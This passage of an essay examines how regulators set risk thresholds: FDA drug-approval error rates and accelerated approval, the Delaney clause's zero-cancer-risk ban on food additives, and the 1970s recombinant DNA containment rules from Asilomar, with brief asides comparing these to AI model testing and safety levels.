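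Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and two colleagues found that the output of drug research had declined in both the United States and Britain, but more in the United States. Regulation therefore probably explains part of the fall. Peltzman's evidence on quality is weaker, because sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients with a disease cannot easily tell a weak drug from a placebo, which is why Congress required controlled trials.

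Counting new drugs also gives the loss of a cure the same weight as the loss of a slightly altered sleeping pill. Judging whether the approval standard is too high requires comparing the harm from approving a bad drug with the harm from rejecting a good one, and the result will differ between diseases.

### An error rate for each disease

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) considered 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. For each, they asked what chance of approving an ineffective drug would minimise the expected harm to patients, instead of accepting the customary 2.5%.

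Their model has two kinds of drug. One has no benefit but does have side effects, and the other has a benefit of a fixed size. Before the trial, each is equally likely. The FDA can make two mistakes:

- It can approve the useless drug, with probability a. Each patient then suffers a harm c₁ from side effects.
- It can reject the effective drug, with probability b. Each patient then suffers a harm c₂ from the untreated disease.

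For N patients, the expected cost is

½ × N × (a × c₁ + b × c₂) + the cost of the trial itself.

A trial causes harm because some participants take a useless drug, and because a larger trial delays an effective drug for everyone else. A lower pass mark makes regulators more likely to approve a useless drug and less likely to reject an effective one, while a larger trial can make both errors less likely. The best design is the combination of pass mark and trial size with the lowest expected harm.

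To measure how bad a disease is, Montazerhodjat and Lo used American health statistics from 2010:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease).

Each year lived with disability is weighted by the severity of the condition, c₂, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. The same formula gives 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment, and this value is used as c₁ for every drug.

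| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the best trial is small and allows a high chance of false approval. For prostate cancer, rejecting a good drug is slightly less bad than approving a useless one, and the usual 2.5% chance of false approval is too high. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version of the analysis, has similar results, with an optimal chance of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate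 cancer.

It is hard to dispute the general conclusion that a deadly disease with no treatment justifies a lower bar, but the exact figures are much less certain. A real drug may have far worse or far milder side effects than the average of 0.07. The assumption that a drug has a 50% chance of working before its trial matters even more. If only one in ten drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the same formula would give a best error rate of about 4% instead of 28%. If the FDA still used 28%, about seven in ten of the drugs it approved for the disease would be useless. Most drugs for pancreatic cancer have failed, so 4% may be closer to the right rate.

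### Accelerated approval

The FDA already has a lower standard for drugs that treat serious diseases, which it created in response to the AIDS crisis. Since 1992 it has been able to grant a drug accelerated approval based on its effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The law still requires substantial evidence, but the evidence can be about the surrogate instead of how long patients live or how well they feel.

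Accelerated approval gives patients early access to a drug in exchange for later proof that it works. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reviews the record of this policy. Patients got early access to drugs for HIV and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. The paper cites an estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022.

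Proof of benefit after accelerated approval has been slow and incomplete. The FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, and about half of these became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. In 2022 government inspectors found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that were past their original completion date. In one of the slowest cases, the FDA approved pralatrexate for a rare lymphoma in 2009, and the confirmatory trial is due to finish in 2030. The company had not started the trial before approval, and recruitment became harder once doctors could prescribe the drug outside a trial.

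The outcomes are clearest for cancer. Of the 52 drugs that Mooghali and colleagues examined, 33 had gained full approval for their original use, 11 had lost approval for it, and the decision on eight was still pending. But full approval doesn't always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or better. Of the cancer drugs that gained accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 for delaying tumour growth, and later gained full approval, a third had failed to show an improvement in survival or quality of life. Some of the trials may have missed an improvement because they were too small or because patients in the comparison group later received the drug.

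Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, shows how a surrogate can mislead. The FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm the benefit, and the drug's toxicity killed some patients, offsetting any gain in survival. The FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer in 2011, after a year of appeals by the manufacturer.

Regulators also often rely on surrogate measures outside this pathway. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a study of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades, in which most approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate measures. A regular approval does not automatically oblige the company to confirm the benefit later, so patients received these drugs on weaker evidence, with no guarantee of further trials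 to strengthen it.

### Aducanumab

The best-known dispute about accelerated approval is over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. It clears plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brain, and many researchers believe these plaques help to cause the disease. Biogen's two large trials measuring patients' memory and thinking had conflicting results. The FDA's outside advisers voted against approval, but in June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval, using the removal of plaque as the surrogate. Three of the advisers resigned.

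A surrogate is most useful when there has not been time to measure the real benefit, but Biogen had measured it and had not produced convincing evidence. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, a congressional investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to get around its normal standard. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to cover the drug unconditionally and demanded more evidence. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and stop the confirmatory trial, which had not yet established whether the drug helped patients.

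The record of similar drugs suggests that the surrogate was weak, though not worthless. Companies have tested eight amyloid-clearing antibodies in large trials. The drugs removed plaque effectively, but only two, lecanemab and donanemab, showed any sign of slowing patients' decline. A drug can therefore have a strong effect on a surrogate while doing patients little good.

### Stricter rules and continued exceptions

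Congress tightened accelerated approval in late 2022. The FDA can now require that a confirming trial be under way before it approves a drug, and it can withdraw a failed drug faster. It took 30 months to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, under the old procedure, and seven months to remove the cancer drug Pepaxto under the new one. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since.

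Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Accelerated approval* that the FDA proposed a definition of "under way" in January 2025. Under the proposal, the company should have begun to enrol patients, be making progress and have a realistic completion date. A broader draft on the pathway, from 2024, was still not final in May 2026, according to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026).

The FDA has still made large exceptions. In 2023 it gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In the trial meant to confirm its benefit, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo improved by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA nevertheless gave it full approval for patients who could still walk, partly because families valued improvements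 on other measures. Several patients then died of acute liver failure. In 2025 the FDA told the manufacturer to stop shipments, but after families protested, it allowed them to resume for patients who could walk.

For very rare diseases, a large trial is impossible. In September 2025 the FDA granted accelerated approval to elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart, after rejecting an application for full approval. The accelerated approval relied on a surrogate, the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee. Fewer than 150 Americans are living with the syndrome. If all of them took the drug and none suffered a particular harm, a rate of 1 in 50 would still be possible under the rule of three.

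### One trial instead of two

In June 2026 the FDA proposed a change that would also affect ordinary drugs. Its draft guidance on evidence would make one good trial, plus "confirmatory evidence" from other sources, the normal route to approval. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the law already allowed this, but the FDA had treated it as the exception. The confirmatory evidence could include trials of the drug in a related disease, trials of similar drugs or, in some cases, knowledge of how the drug acts in the body. Companies and the public had until 22 September 2026 to comment.

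An example with invented figures shows what the second trial adds. Suppose that 1,000 drugs reach their final trials and 100 of them work. Suppose also that an effective drug passes a trial 90% of the time and an ineffective drug passes 2.5% of the time.

- With one trial, 90 effective drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the approved drugs are useless.
- With two trials, 81 effective drugs and fewer than one useless drug pass.

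The second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs, but it also rejects another nine effective ones and delays the rest. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, a single trial would let through 450 effective drugs and about 12 useless ones, so a second trial would be much less useful.

The FDA recognises this in the draft. It warns that a 2.5% chance of error may be too high for a single trial if there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work. For severe or rare diseases without good treatments, it may accept an error rate above 2.5%, because rejecting an effective drug would do more harm. The results of Montazerhodjat and Lo's model depend mainly on these same two factors, but the FDA gives no figures for either and would agree the acceptable error rate with each company in advance.

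A separate draft from February 2026 would go further for treatments tailored to a handful of patients with a known genetic fault. The FDA could approve such a treatment largely on evidence that it corrects the fault and that patients then do better than the usual course of the disease would predict. Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad proposed the idea in 2025 as senior FDA officials, but both have since left those posts. In December 2026 the FDA was again under an acting commissioner, and some analysts expected it to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). A standard that relies so heavily on judgement can change considerably when different people apply it, even if Congress doesn't change the law.

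Dropping a trial also reduces what the FDA knows about harm. If two trials each give a drug to 500 patients and none suffers a particular injury, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 333. With one trial, the bound is 1 in 167. Evidence from similar drugs may make up for the missing trial in showing benefit, but it is less useful for detecting a side effect specific to the new drug. The FDA says in the draft that it may ask for a larger or longer trial when the trial that proves benefit is too small to judge safety.

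## Food additives: a ban on any cancer risk

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms, but it may not do the same for a food additive that causes cancer. In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval for new food additives, and it included a clause proposed by Representative James Delaney. The clause bars the FDA from treating an additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", no matter how small the risk or how useful the additive. Congress passed nearly the same rule for colourings in 1960.

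### Why zero looked workable

Richard Merrill, the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977, writes in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988) that the rule rested on two assumptions, that few additives caused cancer and that those few were a serious danger. In 1957 W. C. Hueper, a government cancer researcher who wanted to forbid carcinogenic additives, could name only four direct food additives, eight colourings and three classes of contaminant as likely targets. Supporters also believed that nobody could determine a safe dose for some carcinogens. A limit of zero was defensible at the time, and it seemed likely to affect few additives.

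The department that oversaw the FDA at first opposed a specific ban. It dropped its opposition when Delaney's revised text left the FDA free to interpret animal tests, and later claimed that the law would mean the same with or without the clause.

Chemists' methods were also crude. Until 1955 chemists usually reported any pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero, so in practice "none" meant an amount too small to measure.

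### How better tests made the rule stricter

New methods soon made tests for pesticide residues more than 1,000 times as sensitive. According to a 1979 government report cited by Merrill, the smallest measurable amounts of chemicals had fallen by a factor of up to ten million since 1930. When FDA researchers analysed 120 foods between 1980 and 1982, they found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of them at levels below the old detection limit of 0.05 parts per million. They would probably have missed those 39 with the methods of 1955.

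Toxicologists were also finding more carcinogens. The National Cancer Institute tested about 200 chemicals in eight years and judged 60% of them carcinogenic, although it had chosen them partly because they already looked suspicious. The clause could therefore apply to more substances each year, even though its wording stayed the same.

The history of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that makes cattle grow faster, shows the effect most clearly. DES causes cancer in animals. In 1962 Congress exempted such drugs from the clause, provided that an FDA-approved method found no residue in the meat. The legal limit was therefore whatever the method could detect. At first chemists found no DES in beef liver if farmers stopped feeding it to cattle 48 hours before slaughter. In 1971 better methods did find it, and the FDA required farmers to stop seven days before slaughter. By mid-1972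 chemists were finding more residues even so, and researchers using radioactive DES later detected traces 120 days after an implant. The FDA withdrew its approvals in 1972 and 1973, lost in court, and ended the use of DES in livestock in 1979.

A threshold based on a test result can move whenever the test improves, which is also a problem for AI developers whose model tests keep changing.

### From zero to one in a million

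In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), Mantel and Bryan of the National Cancer Institute had already suggested an alternative to requiring zero risk. They argued that nobody can determine a safe dose without first defining a permissible risk, however small. They used 1 in 100 million as an example and acknowledged that any such definition was arbitrary.

Confirming such a low risk directly would require testing 300 million animals and finding no tumours, by the rule of three. Mantel and Bryan instead extrapolated from the results at a high dose. They assumed that risk follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution on a logarithmic dose scale, and that each tenfold cut in the dose lowers the risk by one standard deviation. They considered this assumption cautious because risk usually fell faster in experiments.

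Suppose that 100 animals receive a dose and none develops a tumour. At the 99% confidence level, the risk at that dose could still be 4.5%, which lies 1.70 standard deviations below the middle of the distribution. A risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.61 below it. The dose must therefore fall by a factor of

10^(5.61 − 1.70) ≈ 8,000.

For a risk of one in a million, which lies 4.75 standard deviations below the middle, the factor is about 1,100.

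In 1973 the FDA proposed to use this procedure, and the figure of 1 in 100 million, for residues of animal drugs. A company would have to supply a method that could detect any residue posing a lifetime cancer risk above that figure, and the FDA would ignore whatever the method missed. In 1977 it relaxed the figure to 1 in 1 million. The procedure stopped the limit from tightening with every advance in chemistry, but it also meant the FDA knowingly allowed traces of carcinogens in food.

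The FDA justified the change by saying it would not significantly compromise public health. If all 220 million Americans of the time had eaten residues at the new limit throughout their lives, the expected result would have been 220 cancers over about seventy years, or three a year. At the old limit, it would have been about two cancers in seventy years. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), by Cooper, another former chief counsel of the FDA, describes the reasoning that some cancer risks are so small that nobody need be concerned about them. Rodricks (2019), who was a scientist at the FDA in the 1970s, credits the figure to its chief lawyer at the time, Peter Barton Hutt, after extensive discussions.

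One in a million was therefore officials' judgement of what was negligible, and it was a strict one. A lifetime risk of one in a million is about 1 in 70 million a year, far below the one in a million a year that British regulators call broadly acceptable. The figure later spread to other fields, such as the clean-up of hazardous waste. For *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991) asked federal officials who used the figure about its origin, and none could document it.

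The figure also means little without a curve relating dose to risk. By the 1970s scientists thought that a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer, so the risk might fall only in proportion to the dose. On that assumption, the dose in the example would have to fall by a factor of 45,000 to reach a risk of one in a million, compared with 1,100 on Mantel and Bryan's curve. The two curves give permitted doses that differ about fortyfold, and no feasible experiment could show which curve was right at such low doses.

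In other cases, the FDA avoided applying the clause by interpreting it narrowly. In 1973 it proposed allowing selenium in animal feed because selenium seemed to cause cancer only at doses high enough to damage the liver. In 1984 it approved a plastic drinks bottle that could release traces of a carcinogen, reasoning that the carcinogen was only a constituent of the additive. By Merrill's count, the FDA had used the clause to keep a substance out of food only four times by 1988.

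### Saccharin

None of these exceptions fitted saccharin, an artificial sweetener in use since the early 1900s and especially useful to diabetics. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin in food, after a Canadian government study found malignant tumours in male rats. The estimated cancer risk to consumers was roughly 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the level the FDA had just accepted for drug residues. The agency therefore cited the ordinary safety standard as well as the Delaney clause.

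Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested. Congress quickly barred the FDA for two years from restricting saccharin on the basis of the existing animal tests, and had renewed the bar four times by 1988. It left the clause in place for all other additives. Even under the ordinary standard, the FDA could not legally consider an additive's benefits, so only Congress could decide that saccharin was worth the risk.

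Later research traced the rat tumours to a process that does not occur in people, and in 2000 the government's National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 had probably been far too high.

### The courts refuse an exception

After failing to ban saccharin, the FDA tried to interpret the clause as allowing trivial risks. In 1986 it approved two colourings, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for drugs and cosmetics applied to the skin. Both caused cancer in animals, but the FDA estimated that the highest risk to people was 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. It argued that Congress could not have meant to forbid risks so small.

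A federal appeals court overturned the approvals in 1987. The judges agreed that the risks seemed trivial, but held that Congress had intended the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". In 1992 another appeals court ruled the same way against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had refused to revoke its approval of certain pesticides because it considered their cancer risk trivial.

The clause exempted pesticide residues on raw crops, and the exemption carried over to processed food as long as the concentration did not exceed the limit for the raw crop. If processing concentrated the residue above that limit, the residue counted as an additive. A carcinogenic pesticide could therefore be legal on a tomato but illegal in tomato paste.

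Congress ended this arrangement with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which replaced the ban for pesticide residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". The Delaney clause still applied to other additives and to colourings, although some newspapers reported that Congress had repealed it.

### Red No. 3

Red No. 3 is a dye that gives sweets and icing a cherry-red colour. By 1990 the FDA had concluded that it caused thyroid tumours in male rats, and had ended its use in cosmetics and in drugs applied to the skin. But the dye's separate approval for food and swallowed medicines stayed in place until January 2025, when the FDA revoked it in response to a petition from campaign groups. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug manufacturers have until 18 January 2028.

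FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), the order revoking the approval, explains that the rats developed tumours through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats. Tests on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs found no cancer. The FDA estimated people's highest daily intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A daily dose of 35.8 milligrams per kilogram had no harmful effect on the relevant hormones in male rats. The FDA called this a 210-fold margin, although the two figures give a ratio of about 143. It concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard, but that the agency had to revoke the approval "as a matter of law".

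In its public announcement, FDA (2025) went further, saying that claims of a risk to people were "not supported by the available scientific information". If so, the ban will prevent few or no cancers, while manufacturers pay to change their recipes. The FDA made a similar decision in 2018 about several synthetic flavourings. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform*, which considers whether Congress should repeal the clause, notes that the FDA had first produced detailed assessments showing that they posed no risk to public health.

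The clause is still in use. In November 2026 FDA (2026) announced that it would revoke approval for methylene chloride in inks for marking fruit and vegetables. The solvent causes cancer in laboratory animals.

### The case for a fixed ban

The clause means the FDA does not have to use tests on a few hundred rats to estimate tiny risks to people. This is an advantage because such estimates depend heavily on the choice of dose-response curve. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) criticizes formal risk assessment for displacing simpler rules based on precaution, and blames it for much of the United States' failure to control toxic chemicals.

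A fixed rule is also harder to bend under pressure. A congressional committee found that FDA staff and the commissioner were at first unwilling to accept a trivial risk as grounds for approving Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. The White House budget office appears to have played a large, perhaps decisive, part in changing their minds. The Justice Department reportedly insisted that the commissioner withdraw his earlier statements that the colourings caused cancer. The court ignored the late change and enforced the rule as written. If the standard had allowed the FDA more discretion, the approvals might well have survived.

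To enforce the clause, the FDA still has to decide whether a substance "induces cancer", and it can take decades to act. A 1990 petition linked BHA, a preservative, to stomach tumours in animals, and the National Toxicology Program has had it on its list of carcinogens since 1991. The FDA questioned whether the tumours were relevant to people, and BHA is still in use. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the FDA began in 2026 to collect information for a new assessment.

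Defenders also credit the law with putting the burden of proof on manufacturers. According to EXTOXNET's *Food Additive Safety Laws*, the FDA had to show that a food was unsafe until 1958, when companies became responsible for showing that their additives were safe. The wider 1958 law would have made this change even without the Delaney clause. The clause added that a company could not avoid a ban after a positive cancer test by arguing that people would consume very little of the additive.

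The 1958 law makes a large exception to this burden for ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, so companies have been able to introduce some without telling the FDA. Scripps News' *Trump officials propose new scrutiny of food additives and ingredients* (2026) reports that in August 2026 health officials proposed requiring manufacturers to give notice before they use new ingredients.

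A ban triggered by a positive test can also give companies a reason not to test. *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking* warns that treating proven carcinogens much more strictly may discourage careful research. In 1984 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed 8,627 substances used in food and found no toxicity information for 46% of them. Only 5% had enough data for a complete assessment of risk. The clause may not have caused this gap, since testing is expensive and many of the substances were in use before 1958, but it did nothing to fill it. Even on paper, the clause protected people only from additives that someone had tested and found carcinogenic.

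## Recombinant DNA research: containment rules written before any accident

The Delaney clause applied to an additive once someone had found that it caused cancer. But when scientists wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA, nobody had shown that the technique could harm anyone. Researchers make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut DNA from two organisms and join the pieces. They then put the joined molecule into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides.

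### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also considered putting the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and that autumn Berg postponed this part of the work. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, who had issued the American rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research.

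Scientists had a little accidental experience with SV40 itself, because the virus had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine in the late 1950s. When about 100 scientists reviewed the evidence in January 1973, the several million people who had received the vaccine showed no change in the rate or type of cancer. That was reassuring about the virus, although some cancers take decades to appear. But it was little help in predicting what the virus's genes might do inside a gut bacterium.

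Five months later, researchers told a conference that they had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or to other viruses. The request had no legal force, but scientists stopped the work.

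### Asilomar and the four levels

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. They agreed that most experiments should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The organisers admitted that estimating the risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted strict precautions at the beginning and regular revision afterwards.

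| Level of risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazard can be assessed accurately and should be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms, but probably no more harmful than the originals | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
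| High | Potentially severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Laboratories still use a four-level scheme of this kind, which the AI company Anthropic later took as a model for its own safety levels.

The organisers put most weight on the weakened bacteria. If a strain could not survive outside the laboratory, a spill or a technician's mistake would matter much less. The organisers expected such strains to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", but the strains did not yet exist.

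Containment also gave researchers a way to address a problem that *Trust in Science* describes. They could not study the dangers of modified microbes without making some, and microbes can escape and multiply. A new drug can be tested on a few volunteers, but a contagious organism may spread beyond a small trial.

The ranking of experiments was based on plausible reasoning. DNA from mammals and birds seemed more likely than DNA from fish or frogs to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so the rules required stricter containment for it. Nobody estimated how likely such a virus was to be present or to work inside a bacterium, or how many people it might then infect.

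### The guidelines of June 1976

An NIH committee spent a year and a half turning these principles into detailed rules. It received many letters criticizing its July 1975 draft, mostly for being too lax. In December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH (1976) announced the final guidelines on 23 June, and they applied immediately to its own laboratories and to the researchers it funded.

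The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three grades of weakened bacteria, EK1 to EK3. Researchers could use a less secure laboratory if they used safer bacteria. Experiments with random fragments of primate DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3. The guidelines banned some experiments altogether, including those with genes for powerful toxins or DNA from the most dangerous microbes. They also banned any deliberate release of modified organisms.

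The rules allowed no more than 1 in 100 million EK2 bacteria to preserve the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. This limit is easy to test directly in bacteria, although one this low is out of reach of direct testing for an aircraft system. Under the rule of three, the test requires 300 million cells with no survivors, and a single millilitre of dense culture can hold more than that. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama bred a strain that needed nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory and died in bile, and NIH certified it in December 1976.

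But survival was a surrogate for harm. Limiting it restricted how many bacteria might escape and live, but not what harm the survivors could do. On that question, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) acknowledged that, with so little experience to draw on, confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". These scientists believed that harmful organisms were very unlikely to escape, and that any that did would probably do little damage.

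NIH's reason for the second belief was that foreign genes usually burden a bacterium, so it grows more slowly than its natural competitors. In NIH's example, a modified strain that starts as 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly falls to one in a million after about 200 generations, or between eight and nine days if the bacteria divide every hour. NIH noted that a gene for antibiotic resistance could instead help a bacterium survive, which is why the 1974 letter had singled out such genes.

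Inspectors could thus check the air locks, the filters and the strain of bacteria, but they had no level of risk to check the result against. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the rules were not law, though other federal agencies agreed to apply them to the researchers they funded. Private companies could follow them voluntarily.

### Testing the fears

Specialists in infectious disease had played only a small part at Asilomar. In June 1977 about fifty scientists, many of them from that field, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. K-12 came from a hospital patient in the 1920s, and after fifty years in laboratories it had lost much of its ability to live in people. Volunteers who swallowed it got rid of it within days. Even when researchers gave it genes that help other bacteria cause disease, it did not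 behave like a dangerous microbe.

Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting, reported to NIH that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Some of them later objected that his summary played down the separate question of whether K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier gut bacteria before it died.

This biological evidence was stronger evidence of safety than the record of the research itself. By about the start of 1978, scientists had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and had seen no harm. If each study counts as one trial, then by the rule of three the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 study in 80.

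Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH ran the most direct test, a version of an experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily, causes tumours in newborn hamsters and is not known to harm people, so the test animals could stand in for people exposed to a human tumour virus. The team worked in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

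They first needed to know how infectious the virus's DNA was outside a bacterium. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the intact virus at infecting mice. Even so, injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that swallowed micrograms of the DNA did not become infected.

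The team then inserted the viral DNA into weakened *E. coli*, fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. When the researchers extracted the DNA and cut the viral part free, it could infect mice again, which showed that the viral genes were still intact. They also tried two copies joined end to end. Some of this DNA did infect mice when injected, either in purified form or inside a virus that infects bacteria, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

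So the feared route was possible in principle, but it required an injection and an unusual arrangement of genes, and even then it was much less dangerous than the natural virus, which scientists already handled. The result covered only one virus in one weakened strain, so it could not show what would happen with a toxin gene or a hardier host.

### How the rules were relaxed

NIH published the first relaxation before the polyoma results appeared in print in March 1979, so it leaned mainly on expert judgement about K-12.

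| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH exempted five classes of experiment and lowered the containment for many others |
| January 1980 | Most experiments with K-12 moved to P1, the lowest level |
| July 1981 | Most experiments with K-12 became exempt |
| April 1982 | Outright prohibitions gave way to review and approval in advance |

Between the larger revisions, NIH made smaller ones about every three months. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the remaining guidelines voluntary. The NIH committee refused, and the rules stayed compulsory for anyone who took NIH money.

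This correction was much quicker than the Delaney clause allowed. The guidelines were administrative rules that NIH could rewrite, and it had said from the start that it expected to tighten or loosen them.

### Was the precaution worth it?

Within four years, some of the scientists who had called for the pause came to regard their fears as exaggerated. They opposed a law on the subject because they thought it would create an expensive bureaucracy. James Watson publicly regretted signing the 1974 letter, but Berg held in later life that the meeting had earned the public's trust and let the research go on.

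The general pause lasted only about seven months. Some of the later restrictions hindered research more, and work on tumour viruses was delayed longest. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to go to Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare research centre, to use a P4 laboratory. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene chemically, and the FDA approved the resulting insulin in 1982, eight years after the pause began.

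The pause was not necessarily a mistake just because the hazard proved small. Nobody knew this in 1974, and research could resume after a pause, whereas the escape of an organism might have been irreversible. The slow pace of testing is easier to criticise. The 1974 letter had asked NIH to evaluate the hazards by experiment, yet the polyoma results took almost five years, partly because the rules required the strictest containment for the experiment. This made the evidence that could justify relaxing the rules among the hardest to collect.

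The critics are also right that few people from outside science took part. Berg chose the guests himself, and all but 16 journalists and four lawyers were scientists. Fredrickson calls the agreement a commendable achievement but says half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" followed, with hearings, lawsuits and draft bills. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents studied the question for several months, and in 1977 the city allowed the work under slightly stricter conditions than NIH's.

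Scientists saw such local rules as a threat, but Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the rules around Boston helped make the commercial biotechnology industry possible. This is plausible, because NIH's guidelines did not bind companies, while a local ordinance set out what a company had to do and gave its neighbours some say. If Scheffler is right, the public consent that helped the industry came after Asilomar and from outside it.

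Misuse was a more serious omission, because containment protects against accidents but does nothing about people who want an organism to spread. Baltimore told the meeting at the start that biological warfare was not on its agenda. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, discuss the conference alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into effect a month later. The organisers may have thought that weapons were a matter for governments. But the Soviet Union, which had sent scientists to Asilomar and joined the treaty, was secretly applying genetic engineering to weapons.

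The scientists kept national rules fairly similar. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines in both Europe and the United States. If the rules had differed more, researchers in strict countries might have moved their experiments to countries with looser rules.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists now face a similar decision with even less evidence. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would be built from the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains the fear that immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people,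 animals and plants, and most existing antibiotics would not work against it.

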